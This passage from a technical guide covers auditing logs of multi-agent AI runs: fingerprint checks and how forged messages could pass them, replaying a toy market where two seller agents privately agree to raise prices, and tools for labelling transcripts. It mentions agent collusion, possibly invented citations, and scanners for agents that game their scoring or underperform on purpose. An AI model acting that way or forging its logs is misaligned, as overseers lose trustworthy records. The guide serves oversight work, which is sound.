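TOPLOC requires more preparation. While the model generates text, the operator saves a fingerprint of its 128 largest internal values, which rounding affects less than small ones. Each fingerprint covers 32 tokens and takes up 258 bytes. The reviewer later recomputes the values and checks whether they are close enough to the fingerprint. Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected every changed model, prompt or precision in their tests, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues object that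 TOPLOC uses a single threshold for all models and so misses small changes such as compressed weights. Their own fingerprint detected 4-bit compression from two tokens.

Both kinds of fingerprint have a more serious weakness for log review, which is that they show the text went through the model but not that the model wrote it. In the market run, the operator could write seller A's private message by hand, pass it through the model and save valid fingerprints. Forged text is less likely to pass the check with a seed, because handwritten words are unlikely to fit the noise. But A's message has fewer than 30 tokens, and the researchers needed 100 to 500 to detect even text generated with the wrong seed. They tested faulty servers, not edited logs, so nobody knows the error rate for a single forged message.

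All these checks need the model's weights, so only the provider, or an auditor with access inside the company, can run them on a closed model. The checks also need the full input, the sampling settings and preferably the seed. If a hidden instruction is missing from the log, text the model really produced may fail the check. Cryptographic proofs could in principle let outsiders check a closed model, but they are far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system would take about 23 days to generate the proof for a 2,000-token answer.

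### Testing whether a message mattered

Even if a reviewer confirms that A's model wrote the proposal at event 7, the proposal may not have raised the price. To test whether it did, the reviewer can replay events 1 to 6 from the record and create 40 branches. The harness delivers A's message to B in 20 of them and withholds it in the other 20. Everything after that runs live, and the reviewer counts how often both sellers post 18 in the third round in each group.

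The following numbers are constructed to show the calculation, and don't come from a real experiment.

| | Both sellers post 18 | Any other result | Share posting 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message delivered | 17 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Message withheld | 4 | 16 | 0.20 |

The difference between the shares is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if the reviewer repeated the experiment, is

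√(0.85 × 0.15 / 20 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 20) ≈ 0.12.

An approximate 95% interval for the difference extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.41 to 0.89 when rounded outwards. This formula is rough for groups of 20. Luan and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which work better in small samples, for their repair rates. Combining the two groups' Wilson intervals by a standard method (Newcombe's) gives a range of 0.35 to 0.80. Both ranges are well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

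The result supports the claim that, after these six events and with these models, delivering the message makes it much more likely that both sellers will post 18. It doesn't show that private messages raise prices in other markets, because all 40 branches share one history. To test that, the reviewer would have to branch from many separate runs and treat each run as one case. Luan and colleagues do something similar when they compare repair methods, calculating uncertainty by resampling whole cases instead of individual attempts.

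The result also does not prove that the message caused the price in the original run. The sellers reached 18 without the message in four branches, and they might have done so in the original run too.

The results limit how likely this is. Suppose each of the 20 branches with the message had a twin that differed only in lacking it. If the twins behaved like the group without the message, four of them would end at 18 and 16 would not. At most four of the 17 successful branches would then have reached 18 anyway, so the message was necessary in at least 13 of them. It was necessary in at most 16, because only 16 twins would fail to reach 18. The message was thus necessary in between 76% and 94% of successful branches, before allowing for the small sample. The original log can't narrow this range, because it records only what happened with the message.

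A's transcript contains the proposal in all 40 branches, so the experiment measures the effect of B receiving the proposal, not of A deciding to write it. Some of that effect might come from B being contacted at all, rather than from the proposal itself. A third group, in which B receives a harmless private message instead, would help separate the two.

### How many reruns are enough

A single rerun can show that something is possible. If both sellers post 18 even once without the message, the claim that they never do so is false. But one rerun can't show how often something happens or whether a change made a difference. Suppose the message had no effect and the sellers had a 50% chance of reaching 18 in any branch. With one branch run each way, there would still be a 25% chance that the sellers reached 18 only in the branch with the message, which would make the message appear to have raised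 the price.

If everything in the run is deterministic and the reviewer uses the same seed each time, 20 reruns will be identical and provide no more information than one. The reviewer should use a different seed for each branch and record each seed.

The number needed depends mainly on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs roughly

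n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

branches, where p and q are the true shares in the two groups. If the shares are 70% and 30%, that means about 21 branches per group. It takes about 95 if they are 60% and 40%, and 389 if they are 55% and 45%. Twenty branches per group are therefore enough only for large effects.

Showing that a behaviour is rare also takes many reruns. If it doesn't occur in any of n independent reruns, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This upper limit is about 14% after 20 such reruns and 1% after 300.

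The reviewer should choose the event, the outcome and the number of branches before starting. Someone who tests all 12 events in the market log at the 5% level has about a 46% chance of at least one false finding, if no event has any effect and the tests are independent. Luan and colleagues use the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are several comparisons. The reviewer should run branches from the two groups in random order, an option Hagar built into TRACE. The reviewer should also report any branches that crash instead of quietly replacing them, because delivering or withholding the message may have affected how often they crash.

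## Turning a log into a report a stranger can check

A reviewer who has checked a log, and perhaps rerun parts of it, still has to explain the run to people who will never open the log. The report should let these readers trace any claim to the events behind it and find out what the report leaves out. For example, the claim that the two sellers in the market agreed to raise their price should lead readers to events 7 to 10, where A proposes the increase and both sellers act on the proposal. Readers should also be able to learn whether the reviewer looked for private messages in all three rounds or only in the last one.

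A stranger needs more than the raw log to check a run. For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems about how they find out what went wrong in a run. All eight found it mentally demanding to work out from the log what the agents had done overall, and several took notes and reorganised the entries by hand. One often had to judge whether the agents had followed their plan, because the log didn't connect the plan with the actions. Another pointed out that a failed step means little by itself, since a later step may make up for it. These developers were looking at the kind of system they build, so a stranger would presumably find it harder.

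### Six ways to show a run

| View | What a reader can find out | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | What one agent received, wrote and did | What the other agents did in the meantime |
| Timeline | When the work changed, and what else happened around that point | The text itself, and often how long each step took |
| Message sequence diagram | Who told whom what, and in which order | Influence through shared files, and the work between messages |
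| Graph of shared files | Whose work an agent could have built on | Direct messages, and whether the agent used what it opened |
| Table of who knew what and when | Whether a decision made sense given the agent's information | What the agent concluded from that information |
| Map playback | Where simulated agents went and whom they met | The memories, plans and messages behind their movements |

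Whoever writes the report chooses which of these views to show, and that choice determines what readers can notice. The market run is small enough to show this effect in full. Here is the run as a price chart, with A and B marking the price each seller posted.

```
Price
  18 |                            A B
  17 |
  16 |
  15 |
  14 |    A B
  13 |                A B
     +------------------------------------
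        Round 1     Round 2     Round 3
```

The chart accurately shows the price falling by 1 and then rising by 5, and a reader could think of several innocent explanations, such as an increase in the sellers' costs. The diagram below shows the third round as a message sequence, with time running downwards. The double line is a private message, and the single lines are public ones.

```
Event   Seller A                Seller B                  Buyer
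            |                       |                       |
7, 8        |== private: post 18 ==>|                       |
9           |<------ posts 18 ------|------ posts 18 ------>|
10          |------ posts 18 ------>|---------------------->|
11          |<----------------------|<--- buys from A ------|
            |                       |                       |
```

The first arrow, a proposal, explains the jump in price. Even an improved price chart couldn't show it, because the chart plots only prices. A finer time axis would make the chart more misleading, since it would show B raising its price first. The sequence diagram would look just as complete without the first arrow, so if the author drew it from only the events the buyer could see, a reader couldn't tell that a message was missing. The caption should therefore state which channels the diagram covers.

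The public arrows also point to everyone who could see a price, including those who had not yet received it. A table of what each participant knew at each time shows who had received it.

| Information | Seller A | Seller B | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's opening price of 14 | Received it by event 5 | Posted it at event 2 | Received it by event 3 |
| A's proposal to post 18 | Wrote it at event 7 | Received it at event 8 | Never had access |
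| B's price of 18 | Received it by event 10 | Posted it at event 9 | Received it by event 11 |
| The buyer's claim to have paid 16 | Could see it after event 11, but made no further decision | Could see it after event 11, but made no further decision | Wrote it at event 11 |
| The final balances | Never had access | Never had access | Never had access |

The second row shows that the buyer's purchase at 18 is no evidence that it accepted the agreement, because the buyer had no way of knowing an agreement existed. Building the table requires a log that records who could see each event and what caused it, as the Werewolf log largely does.

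An estimate of what an agent had reason to believe is a useful benchmark for judging its decisions, but it doesn't belong in a column headed "knew", because the agent may not have believed it. Gao and colleagues report that, on their measure, the Werewolf players' actions were only about 0.21 consistent with the log's estimates of whom they had reason to suspect.

### Views for longer runs

A sequence diagram of three agents fits on a page, but 79 sub-agents are too many, so people mostly use timelines for longer runs. *Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) presents a simple timeline for a single coding agent. Each step is a small rectangle in a row that runs from left to right. Below this row are four copies of it, each highlighting one kind of step: looking for files, reading them, changing them, or running something such as a test. The other steps stay visible in grey so that readers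 keep their place. Clicking a rectangle opens the commands and outputs for that step.

Kawamoto and colleagues ran the same agent ten times on each of two real software bugs, with the same instructions each time. In two attempts at the first bug, the agent pursued a similar repair, but it kept testing its edits in one and never tested them in the other. Someone who compared only the finished code couldn't have known this. For the second bug, they picked two attempts that had used many tokens. A graph under the timeline, which separates the model's output from the results of its tools, showed that the agent had used its tokens going back and forth between possible repairs in one attempt and opening very large files in the other.

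The horizontal axis shows only the order of steps, so a two-second step looks the same as a twenty-minute one. Simple rules sort the steps by command name, and nobody has yet checked how often they missort them. Kawamoto and colleagues also chose which attempts to show, so their examples are evidence of what a reader can notice on a timeline, but not of whether readers notice more with a timeline than without one.

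Sheng and colleagues tested whether a better view helps. Their tool describes a run in three layers. The top layer covers the overall plan and how it went, the middle layer covers the actions that served each part of the plan, and the bottom layer contains the logged operations. Twelve developers diagnosed a faulty system both with all three layers and with only the bottom one. With all three, they found more potential errors and reported less mental effort. This is encouraging, but they did not necessarily find more real errors. A language model writes the top two layers, so a reader who doesn't check the logged operations is relying on the model's account of them. The tool is for systems in which one agent directs the others, and the market has no such agent.

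These views show one run at a time. *InconLens* (2026) describes a tool for examining why repeated runs of the same system turn out differently. According to the paper, developers still mostly read each log in isolation, with little help comparing them. A reviewer who creates 40 branches of the market run would have the same difficulty. The report should at least give the outcome of every branch and link to its log, so that readers can open logs the author didn't pick.

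### Playing back a simulated world

A map with moving figures is the obvious way to show a run whose agents live in a simulated place, but it can leave out most of what determines their behaviour. The best-known early example of such agents is Generative Agents, a 2023 project by Park and colleagues. *Minimal Local Simulation Foundations for LLM- and VLM-Driven Agents* (2026) describes it as a demonstration of agents interacting socially in a two-dimensional town. *The Energy Society* (2026) explains that each agent stored its experiences in ordinary language, retrieved the relevant ones, drew more general reflections from them, and used all of this to decide what to do next. Someone watching a character walk across town would see the result of this process but not the steps.

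*Minimal Local Simulation Foundations* gives a newer example of the problem. Twenty agents move around a grid with a café and a library, and two fires break out. Each agent decides where to go from what it can perceive nearby and the messages it has received. On a map, an agent that leaves the café because it noticed a fire looks the same as one that leaves because a neighbour told it to. A reader who wants to know how warnings spread, including false ones, needs to know why each agent moved, and the map doesn't show that.

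One remedy is to connect the map to the text. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents navigate New York. The map draws their routes along the streets, and a separate viewer links each movement to the reasoning that the model wrote at that step. A reviewer would still need to know whether the map is showing a recording, because people use the same interface to run the simulation and to inspect it afterwards. The routes also come from a commercial directions service, so a line on the map might trace positions from the log or a path that the service calculated between two of them.

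Another remedy is to replace the map with a timeline. AgentLens, which *Within the MDT Room* (2026) mentions in a survey of such tools, shows a simulation as a timeline with several levels of detail and lets the user trace an event back to what led to it. This seems better than a map for claims about why an agent did something, though a map is still a good first page for a reader who has never seen the simulated world.

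### How Transect builds a report

Transect, software that Pilditch and colleagues developed at UK AISI with Meridian Labs, comes closest to meeting the two-part test for a long multi-agent run. It works in five stages.

1. Ingest: Transect reads a log from Inspect or from the agent harness OpenClaw, and numbers the models' outputs in order. Each output is one turn, and everything in the report takes its position from these numbers.
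2. Select: the analyst picks a task and one or more attempts at it.
3. Scan: structural scanners collect token counts, context compactions and messages from a human operator, and judged scanners sort the agents' work into categories.
4. Store: the results go into tables, with one row for each turn, phase of work or sub-agent. The tables also keep the separate answer from every judge.
5. Render: Transect produces a web page with a timeline, a card for each phase, and excerpts from the transcript that the reader can expand.

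The analyst defines the categories in a file called the Spec, which is written once for a whole family of evaluations, such as all tests of AI research ability. The Spec also describes the task, and subject experts can help draw the boundaries between categories. The case below uses a category called "falsification", which covers only tests for which the agent decided in advance what would count as failure. The judge and the number of passes are separate settings.

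Pilditch and colleagues want analysts to fix the categories before they compare runs. An analyst who can adjust the categories, the judge and the unit of analysis after seeing the results can reach a finding that nobody else can reproduce through a series of reasonable-looking choices. With a shared Spec, a reader can at least tell whether two reports differ because the agents behaved differently or because someone changed a definition.

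Transect's documentation is unusually open about what the reports leave out, and some of it would surprise a reader who saw only the finished page:

- If the analyst doesn't choose an attempt, Transect takes the earliest one that the log marks as successful. A report made this way doesn't describe a typical attempt.
- The built-in scanner for phases gives the judge at most 300 characters from each message, along with the names of the tools the agent used.
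- The coloured band of phases has no gaps, but the judge did not classify every turn in it. Some turns take their label from the phase around them.
- The label on a sub-agent normally describes what the orchestrator asked for. A sub-agent that had instructions to survey the literature, and spent its whole run fixing code, would still count as a literature sub-agent.
- A language model writes the headline and summary on each card. The agreement figures for the labels don't cover this text.

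The tables record how each turn got its label, and a section at the end of the page lists how many transcripts each scanner completed and which errors occurred. A careful author would also repeat the most important omissions next to the claims they affect.

### What the report showed about one run

Pilditch and colleagues work through the machine-learning research run described at the start. The agent had to find a way to warn the users of a prediction model when new data had changed enough to make the model less accurate. The method had to ignore harmless changes and work without the correct answers for the new data. Human researchers had already written a paper on this question but not published it, so the agent's paper could be compared with theirs.

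The run is too long to follow from its transcripts alone, with about 554 orchestrator tool calls, 79 sub-agent launches, 57 operator messages, 8 compactions and 13 million tokens. The report puts six layers on one timeline: two sets of activity labels, the references the agent had found, the sub-agents, the operator's messages, and the size of the orchestrator's context. Together, they show that the agent spent a long opening period mostly sorting out permissions and tools with the operator's help. It then alternated between building benchmarks, evaluating models and trying to refute its own method. Towards the end, it wrote and reviewed the manuscript, with many sub-agents working on citations, drafts and reviews.

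The token figures make the imbalance clearer. Transect uses a different measure here from the one that gave 13 million. This one roughly counts what each agent newly read as well as what it wrote, and comes to 14.5 million. The agents used 7.8 million of these tokens to review their own paper and 2.9 million to write it, about three quarters of the total. Engineering work unrelated to the research took another 2.2 million. Thinking up solutions accounts for about 22,000, or 0.15%, although some of that thinking may have been counted under other labels.

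Pilditch and colleagues also looked up every cited work in three public registries. They confirmed 20 of the agent's 46 references, found matching titles for another 8, and found nothing for 18. For the human paper, only 4 of 69 remained unconfirmed. A missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented a source, but a reviewer can check those 18 by hand.

One of the report's charts is easier to misread. It counts how often a new phase began within three steps after an operator's message (18 of 57) or a compaction (3 of 8). Pilditch and colleagues warn that these counts don't show an effect, since an operator may write because the work is already changing direction. Many of these coincidences would also occur by chance, because the judge divided the 580 outputs into 129 phases, so a new phase starts every four or five outputs on average. The chart would be more useful if it also gave the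 count for randomly chosen moments.

### Two labels out of 580

The agent seems to have rarely formed hypotheses. A judge, again Claude Opus 4.7, read each of the orchestrator's 580 outputs along with up to three outputs before and after it, and labelled its main research activity with one of ten categories or "other". It did this five times, and the most frequent label counted. Only two outputs were labelled as hypothesising, compared with 56 as reflecting and 27 as interpreting evidence. None was labelled as planning a statistical analysis.

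A missing label is weak evidence that something didn't happen, so the labels don't establish that the agent had hardly any ideas. Each output gets a single label, so an idea that comes up during debugging counts as debugging. The labels also cover only the orchestrator, while sub-agents generated most of the text. Some reasoning may never have reached the transcript.

The two labels suggest that the judge missed something. In both cases the orchestrator planned theoretical work on a detection method it had already proposed, and delegated that work to a sub-agent. The definition of hypothesising covers proposing a new method, so the judge should arguably have labelled some earlier output too, unless the idea took shape gradually or came from a sub-agent. If the judge recognises only one hypothesis in ten, two labels would correspond to about 20 real cases. Nobody has measured the true proportion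 for this run.

The report is still better than a vague impression that the agent lacked ideas, because a reader can open the two outputs, read the definition, look at neighbouring outputs with other labels, and argue for a different count. The pattern also fits the opinion of the researchers who ran the original evaluation. They thought the agents produced thorough negative results but few new ideas. The token figures fit the pattern too, but they aren't independent support because they use activity labels from the same judge.

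The report also shows how often the five labelling passes agreed. All five chose the same research activity for 474 outputs (81.7%) and the same label from a second set, specific to this paper, for 476 (82.1%). A grey strip below the timeline marks the outputs on which they disagreed, and its shade depends on how many of the ten possible pairs of passes disagree. If four passes choose one label and the fifth chooses another, four of the ten pairs disagree, or 40%. The labels for reflecting and for interpreting evidence were among the least consistent. Agreement between passes measures how consistently this judge answers, and a unanimous label can still be wrong.

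### Why opening a file doesn't show use

Pilditch and colleagues' scanner matched 922 file accesses between sessions. Of these, 614 were in the manuscript folder, and 102 were to a single draft of the experiments section. A reviewer can start with these files, because most of the recorded exchange took place around the writing of the paper.

The report also tries to give each access a purpose, such as responding to a review. Fixed rules assigned a purpose to 150 accesses, and the judge assigned one to another 214, with all five passes agreeing on 166 of those. The other 558 accesses, 61% of the total, have no clear purpose. A chart of purposes that left them out would cover only 39% of the accesses but appear to cover them all.

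Even when an agent's purpose in opening another agent's file is clear, that doesn't prove it used the contents. When the sub-agent told to fix the paper's presentation opened the third review, all five passes classified this as responding to an assessment. But if its instructions described the findings in enough detail, it could have made every correction without using the file.

To show that an agent used a file, a reviewer has to find something in the agent's later work that was in the file and that the agent couldn't have got elsewhere. The reviewer therefore needs to know which version of the file the agent opened, what text the tool returned, what the agent's instructions already contained, and what the agent changed afterwards. Pilditch and colleagues say it would help to record file versions and the text returned by each reading, and both are easy to add before a run. Without these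 records, the report should say that the agent "opened" the file and avoid words such as "used" or "followed".

### Inspect Scout and Docent

Transect works best on one long run. Reviewers often need to answer one question across hundreds or thousands of transcripts, and two other tools are better for that.

Transect does its scanning with a library called Inspect Scout. UK AISI built Scout with Meridian Labs, and the US standards agency NIST contributed to its guidance on reviewing transcripts. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* explains that a scanner can ask a language model a question, search for fixed words such as "password", or run any code the reviewer writes. Its answers can include references to numbered messages, so the reader can go from an answer to the text. Scout also imports logs from several other tools, which helps outsiders who can't choose how the operator recorded the run.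 METR also uses Scout, and its *Running Scout Scans* shows scanners for agents that exploit flaws in their scoring, agents that underperform on purpose, and broken test environments.

UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends reading at least a few transcripts by hand before designing a scanner, then comparing a sample of the scanner's results with human judgement. Reading first is sensible because a reviewer who starts by designing the scanner may find only what they already expected.

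For a multi-agent run, the settings largely determine what a scan covers. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* describes a mode in which Scout scans each agent's conversation separately and returns one result per agent. A depth setting controls how many levels of the hierarchy it scans. At depth 1 it covers only the top-level agent, which in the research run would have left out most of the generated text. By default it covers every level, but it skips helper agents that answer only once, such as a program that checks commands before they run. That helper's answer could be the most important one in the log if a reviewer wants to know who approved a destructive command.

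Two other defaults can affect a result just as much. According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, the standard scanner removes system messages before it gives a transcript to the judge. If the operator's system message in the market run included an instruction to cooperate, a judge asked whether seller A had proposed the agreement on its own initiative might never receive that instruction. When a conversation is too long for the judge, Scout splits it into segments and combines the answers. It averages numerical ratings by default, so one segment rated 10 for severity and nine rated 0 give a result of 1. The reviewer can change all of these settings, and a report that relies on Scout should state them.

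Scout scans each agent separately, so it doesn't by itself connect what two agents did. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, makes that easier because it stores a multi-agent run as a single object with several transcripts, and the judge can receive all of them at once. For long material, Transluce suggests summarising each transcript first and then analysing the summaries.

Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains how an investigation in Docent works. A query step selects data with a restricted form of the database language SQL, and a reading step gives each selected row to a language model with a prompt. In the documentation's example, a query picks 100 transcripts and a reading step summarises the agent's mistakes in each. A second query gathers the 100 summaries, and a final reading step sorts them into five to ten groups. The plan keeps every query, prompt and result, so anyone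 who reads the queries can see which runs the analysis covered and whether it left out, say, all the successful ones.

A reading step can cite only the material it received, so the groups in the example can point to summaries but not to transcripts. To check a group, a reader has to go from the group to the summary and from there to the passage. Docent also hides scores, settings and other metadata from the judge unless the analyst includes them. This default is useful when knowing the score might sway the judge, but the analyst has to change it when the question is about the settings.

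When a report compares two transcripts, Transluce recommends having a language model measure the same thing in each one separately, such as how long the agent explored before it started work, and then comparing the numbers. A model asked to compare the transcripts directly will probably describe a difference whether or not there is a real one.

| A reviewer wants to | Transect | Inspect Scout | Docent |
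|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one long run from start to finish | Timeline with cards for each phase | Viewer that shows the agents as a tree | Transcripts, with summaries on request |
| Look for one behaviour in many runs | Several attempts at one task at a time | Thousands of transcripts in parallel | Queries that choose the runs, then a judge |
| Get from a finding to the text | Link from each label to its turn | References to numbered messages | Citations to passages, sometimes through a summary |
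| See what the analysis left out | Source of each label, and a section on coverage | The scanner's code and settings | The query and prompt of each step |
| Ask a new question | Write another scanner, or use the exported tables | Write another scanner | Add a step to the plan |

The tools also differ in what an outsider needs to open the result. A Transect page works in an ordinary browser and contains its own excerpts, so an operator can send it as a file. To read a Scout result, an outsider needs the Scout viewer or some experience with data tables. The owner of a Docent collection can share it with named people, an organisation or the public, and public access is read-only by default.

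A Transect page with the full transcripts is probably the best starting point for an outside review of a single multi-agent run, with Scout or Docent for questions that come up while reading the page. The transcripts are necessary because a reader who has only the page's excerpts can check the labels against them but can't see what happened in the rest of the run.

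## Checking labels and summaries written by language models

A language model produces most of what a reader sees on a Transect page, apart from the excerpts and the counts of recorded facts. Outside reviewers usually have to rely on model-written labels because there is too much to read without them. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. Reading them at half an hour each would take one person almost two years of full-time work.

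Pilditch and colleagues add that reviewers' time can't grow as fast as the volume of transcripts. They also warn that a model judge produces more text to check and can sound more certain than it should. In practice, models read everything first and people read the parts the models pick out, so a model's mistake can keep people from seeing an important passage.

### The same answer or the right answer

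A label is repeatable if the judge gives the same label when asked again, and valid if it is correct. All five of Transect's passes agreed on 81.7% of outputs, but this figure measures only repeatability.

Asking a judge the same question several times and taking the majority answer reduces random errors. If a judge gets a yes-or-no label wrong 20% of the time, and its errors in different passes are unrelated, the majority of five passes will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But errors often have the same cause in every pass. For example, Scout's standard scanner removes the operator's system message by default, and a judge that never receives that message can give the same wrong answer in all five passes.

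Disagreement between passes is therefore a good reason to doubt a label, but agreement is only a weak reason to trust it. An analyst can learn more by changing something that shouldn't affect the judge's decisions. Transect comes with instructions for renaming the categories while keeping their definitions the same. If the judge then sorts items into different categories, it was relying on the names.

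To establish validity, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the judge. Sometimes the environment provides it. For example, the market's balances show what the buyer paid. For a category such as "hypothesising", the only available standard is how informed people would label the same passage, and they don't always agree.

### How well people agree

Simple agreement rates can be misleading when one label is very common. Suppose two people each call 90% of transcripts harmless, and choose them at random. They will still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of transcripts. Kappa corrects for this:

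κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P is the share of pairs of labels that agree and P_e is the share that would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If the two people agreed on 91% of transcripts, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators.

Luan and colleagues give unusually full figures for SymTrace's data set of 536 failed multi-agent runs. Three people with software backgrounds practised on examples and then labelled every run independently. They chose all the failure types that applied, named the main one, and marked the earliest event with a correctable error that led to the failure.

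| Decision | Fleiss' kappa | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of event where the failure took hold (such as a tool call) | 0.81 | 91.04% |
| Main failure type | 0.62 | 85.63% |
| Complete set of failure types | 0.57 | 52.24% |
| Whether the agents repeated themselves or stopped making progress | 0.37 | 68.84% |
| Exact event | Not defined, because every run has different events | 73.88% |

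At least two annotators chose the same event in 95.90% of runs, so an annotator scored against another's choices would get about 81% on average. That is a practical ceiling for a judge. A judge could match one set of human labels more closely, but the extra agreement might only mean that it had learned those annotators' habits.

A fourth person then reviewed each run and its three sets of labels, and could overrule all of them. The final failure types differed from the pooled labels (every type that at least one annotator had chosen) in 113 runs, or 21.08%. The fourth reviewer added 123 labels that nobody had given and removed 69, including 16 that all three annotators had given. Of the additions, 86 were for repetition or lack of progress, the type on which the annotators agreed least. Labels that human annotators agree on unanimously may therefore be wrong too, unless the fourth reviewer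 was mistaken. Luan and colleagues leave a wider independent check to future work.

The kappa of 0.62 for the main failure type doesn't seem to fit the other published figures. Pairs of annotators agreed 89.86% of the time, so a kappa of 0.62 implies chance agreement of about 73%, which requires the annotators to have given at least 73% of their labels to a single type. But the most common type covers only 38% of runs in the final labels, and the fourth reviewer changed too few labels to explain the difference. If the annotators' labels were spread like the final ones, kappa would be about 0.86. Luan and colleagues released the original labels, so a reader can recalculate kappa.

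### How well models find the fault

Finding the event that made a run fail is probably the most studied task for models that read multi-agent logs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this event as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model names that step. Agent accuracy also counts runs in which the model names the wrong step but the right agent. In a run with 100 steps and three equally active agents, a random guess would have a one in three chance of naming the right agent and a 1% chance of naming the right step.

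Much of this work builds on three resources from 2025. Who&When deals with identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. TRAIL tests whether models can locate errors in recorded agent runs. MAST lists 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, and Luan and colleagues derived their failure types from it.

The newest scores are still well below the human figure, though the comparison is rough because the annotators in SymTrace's study worked on different runs. *BLADE* (October 2026) reports step accuracy of 57.6% and agent accuracy of 66.8%, averaged over five sets of failed runs. The best scores among the seven methods it was compared with were 52.0% for steps and 64.0% for agents. The 52.0% came from the simplest method, All-at-once, which gives a model the whole log and has it answer in one go, so more elaborate methods have gained rather little.

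*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also finds that every method it tested on Who&When is much better at naming the agent than the step. Its own method, which follows how an error spreads between agents, remained relatively good at finding the step in longer logs, but it named the right agent less often in some of them. The paper suggests that a method built around one pattern of failure may miss others.

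A model that writes out its reasoning may not be the best tool for finding the step that caused a failure. Zhu (2026) argues in *StepFinder* that repetitive and irrelevant log entries distract language models. The paper's lightweight program scores each step without generating text. On Who&When, it located the faulty step more often than the language-model methods did, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them.

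These benchmarks have two limits that matter to a reviewer. First, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), they contain only 184 runs, which come from two systems, CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, using GPT-4o, a model that is now old. Second, all the runs failed and the model being tested has this information, so its score doesn't measure how often it would report an error in a run where nothing went wrong.

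Because step accuracy is below 60%, a person should check a located event before reporting it as the cause. The event is still a good place to start reading, since a reviewer who opens the log a few steps too early or too late will probably find the right event.

### Correcting a count

False alarms matter most when a reviewer wants to know how common something is. Suppose a judged scanner checks 1,000 transcripts and flags 60 for a secret price agreement. The true share probably isn't 6%, because some flags are false and the scanner misses some agreements.

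Sensitivity is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the scanner flags. Specificity is the share of transcripts without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged. If p is the true share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the scanner should flag a share of

q = p · Se + (1 − p) · (1 − Sp),

where the first part is correct flags and the second is false ones. Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

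Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it for medical tests. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the result is

p = (0.06 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.78 ≈ 5.1%.

About 51 transcripts would then contain an agreement. The scanner flagged 41 of them, missed 10, and wrongly flagged 19 others. The corrected share is close to the original 6% only because the false flags and the misses partly cancel out.

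The next table keeps the 60 flags and the sensitivity of 0.80, and changes only the specificity.

| Specificity | Estimated true share | Correct flags | False flags | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6.3% | 51 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.98 | 5.1% | 41 | 19 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 1.3% | 11 | 49 | 3 |
| 0.94 | 0% | 0 | 60 | 0 |

When specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.95, the estimate drops by almost three quarters. At 0.94, false flags alone would account for all 60 flags. Sensitivity has a much smaller effect here. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.60, with specificity at 0.98, would raise the estimate only to 6.9%.

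When a behaviour is rare, even a small error rate produces many false flags, because transcripts without the behaviour vastly outnumber those with it. If only one transcript in 1,000 contained an agreement, a scanner with a specificity of 0.98 would produce about 20 false flags and probably one correct one for every 1,000 scanned. A headline such as "2% of runs showed collusion" could be almost entirely wrong, even though the scanner classified about 98% of the transcripts correctly.

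Measuring specificity precisely enough takes a lot of human labelling. Suppose people check 200 transcripts that contain no agreement and find that the scanner wrongly flagged four. The measured specificity is 0.98, but its 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.95 to 0.99. Using the unrounded ends of that interval in the formula gives a true share between 1.3% and 6.6%, even if the sensitivity is assumed to be known exactly. The error rates may also change with the material. A scanner tested on three-round markets may do much worse on a run with 500 steps.

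For rare behaviour, it is better for people to read every flagged transcript, because that removes the false flags directly and leaves only the misses to estimate. In the example, dividing the 41 confirmed cases by the sensitivity of 0.80 again gives an estimate of about 51.

The missed agreements are among the 940 unflagged transcripts, and a small sample may not include any. If there are 10, a random sample of 100 has about a 33% chance of including none, and a sample of 300 has about a 2% chance. Finding none in a sample of 100 is consistent with up to about 3% of the unflagged transcripts containing an agreement. That would be about 28 agreements beyond the 41 confirmed, and a report should include that figure.

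### Questions a judge can answer

Some questions are harder for a model than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that AI companies were using internally. According to the summary in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), when progress was easy to verify, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or the ability to model an adversary.

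METR's finding is relevant to agents that analyse logs, though it isn't specifically about them. It is easy to check whether an agent has found every message that mentions a price, but deciding whether a seller meant an ambiguous message as an offer, a joke or a trap takes the kind of judgement that METR found the agents lacked. Models have improved since the spring, but the investigators of the July incident still described the agents that did much of their analysis as often unreliable.

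A reviewer can make a judgement cheaper to verify by requiring evidence for it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REALCLI*, do this thoroughly in a benchmark of 101 command-line tasks, where a simulated user interrupts the agent with corrections, new requirements and requests. A judge built on Claude Opus 4.8 scores how well the agent worked with the user. The benchmark has 1,658 checklist items, and each states in advance what counts as a failure. The judge has to follow several further rules:

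- Every verdict must cite a file and a turn or record, or it is invalid.
- If the agent claims to have done something, an action or the state of the environment must confirm it.
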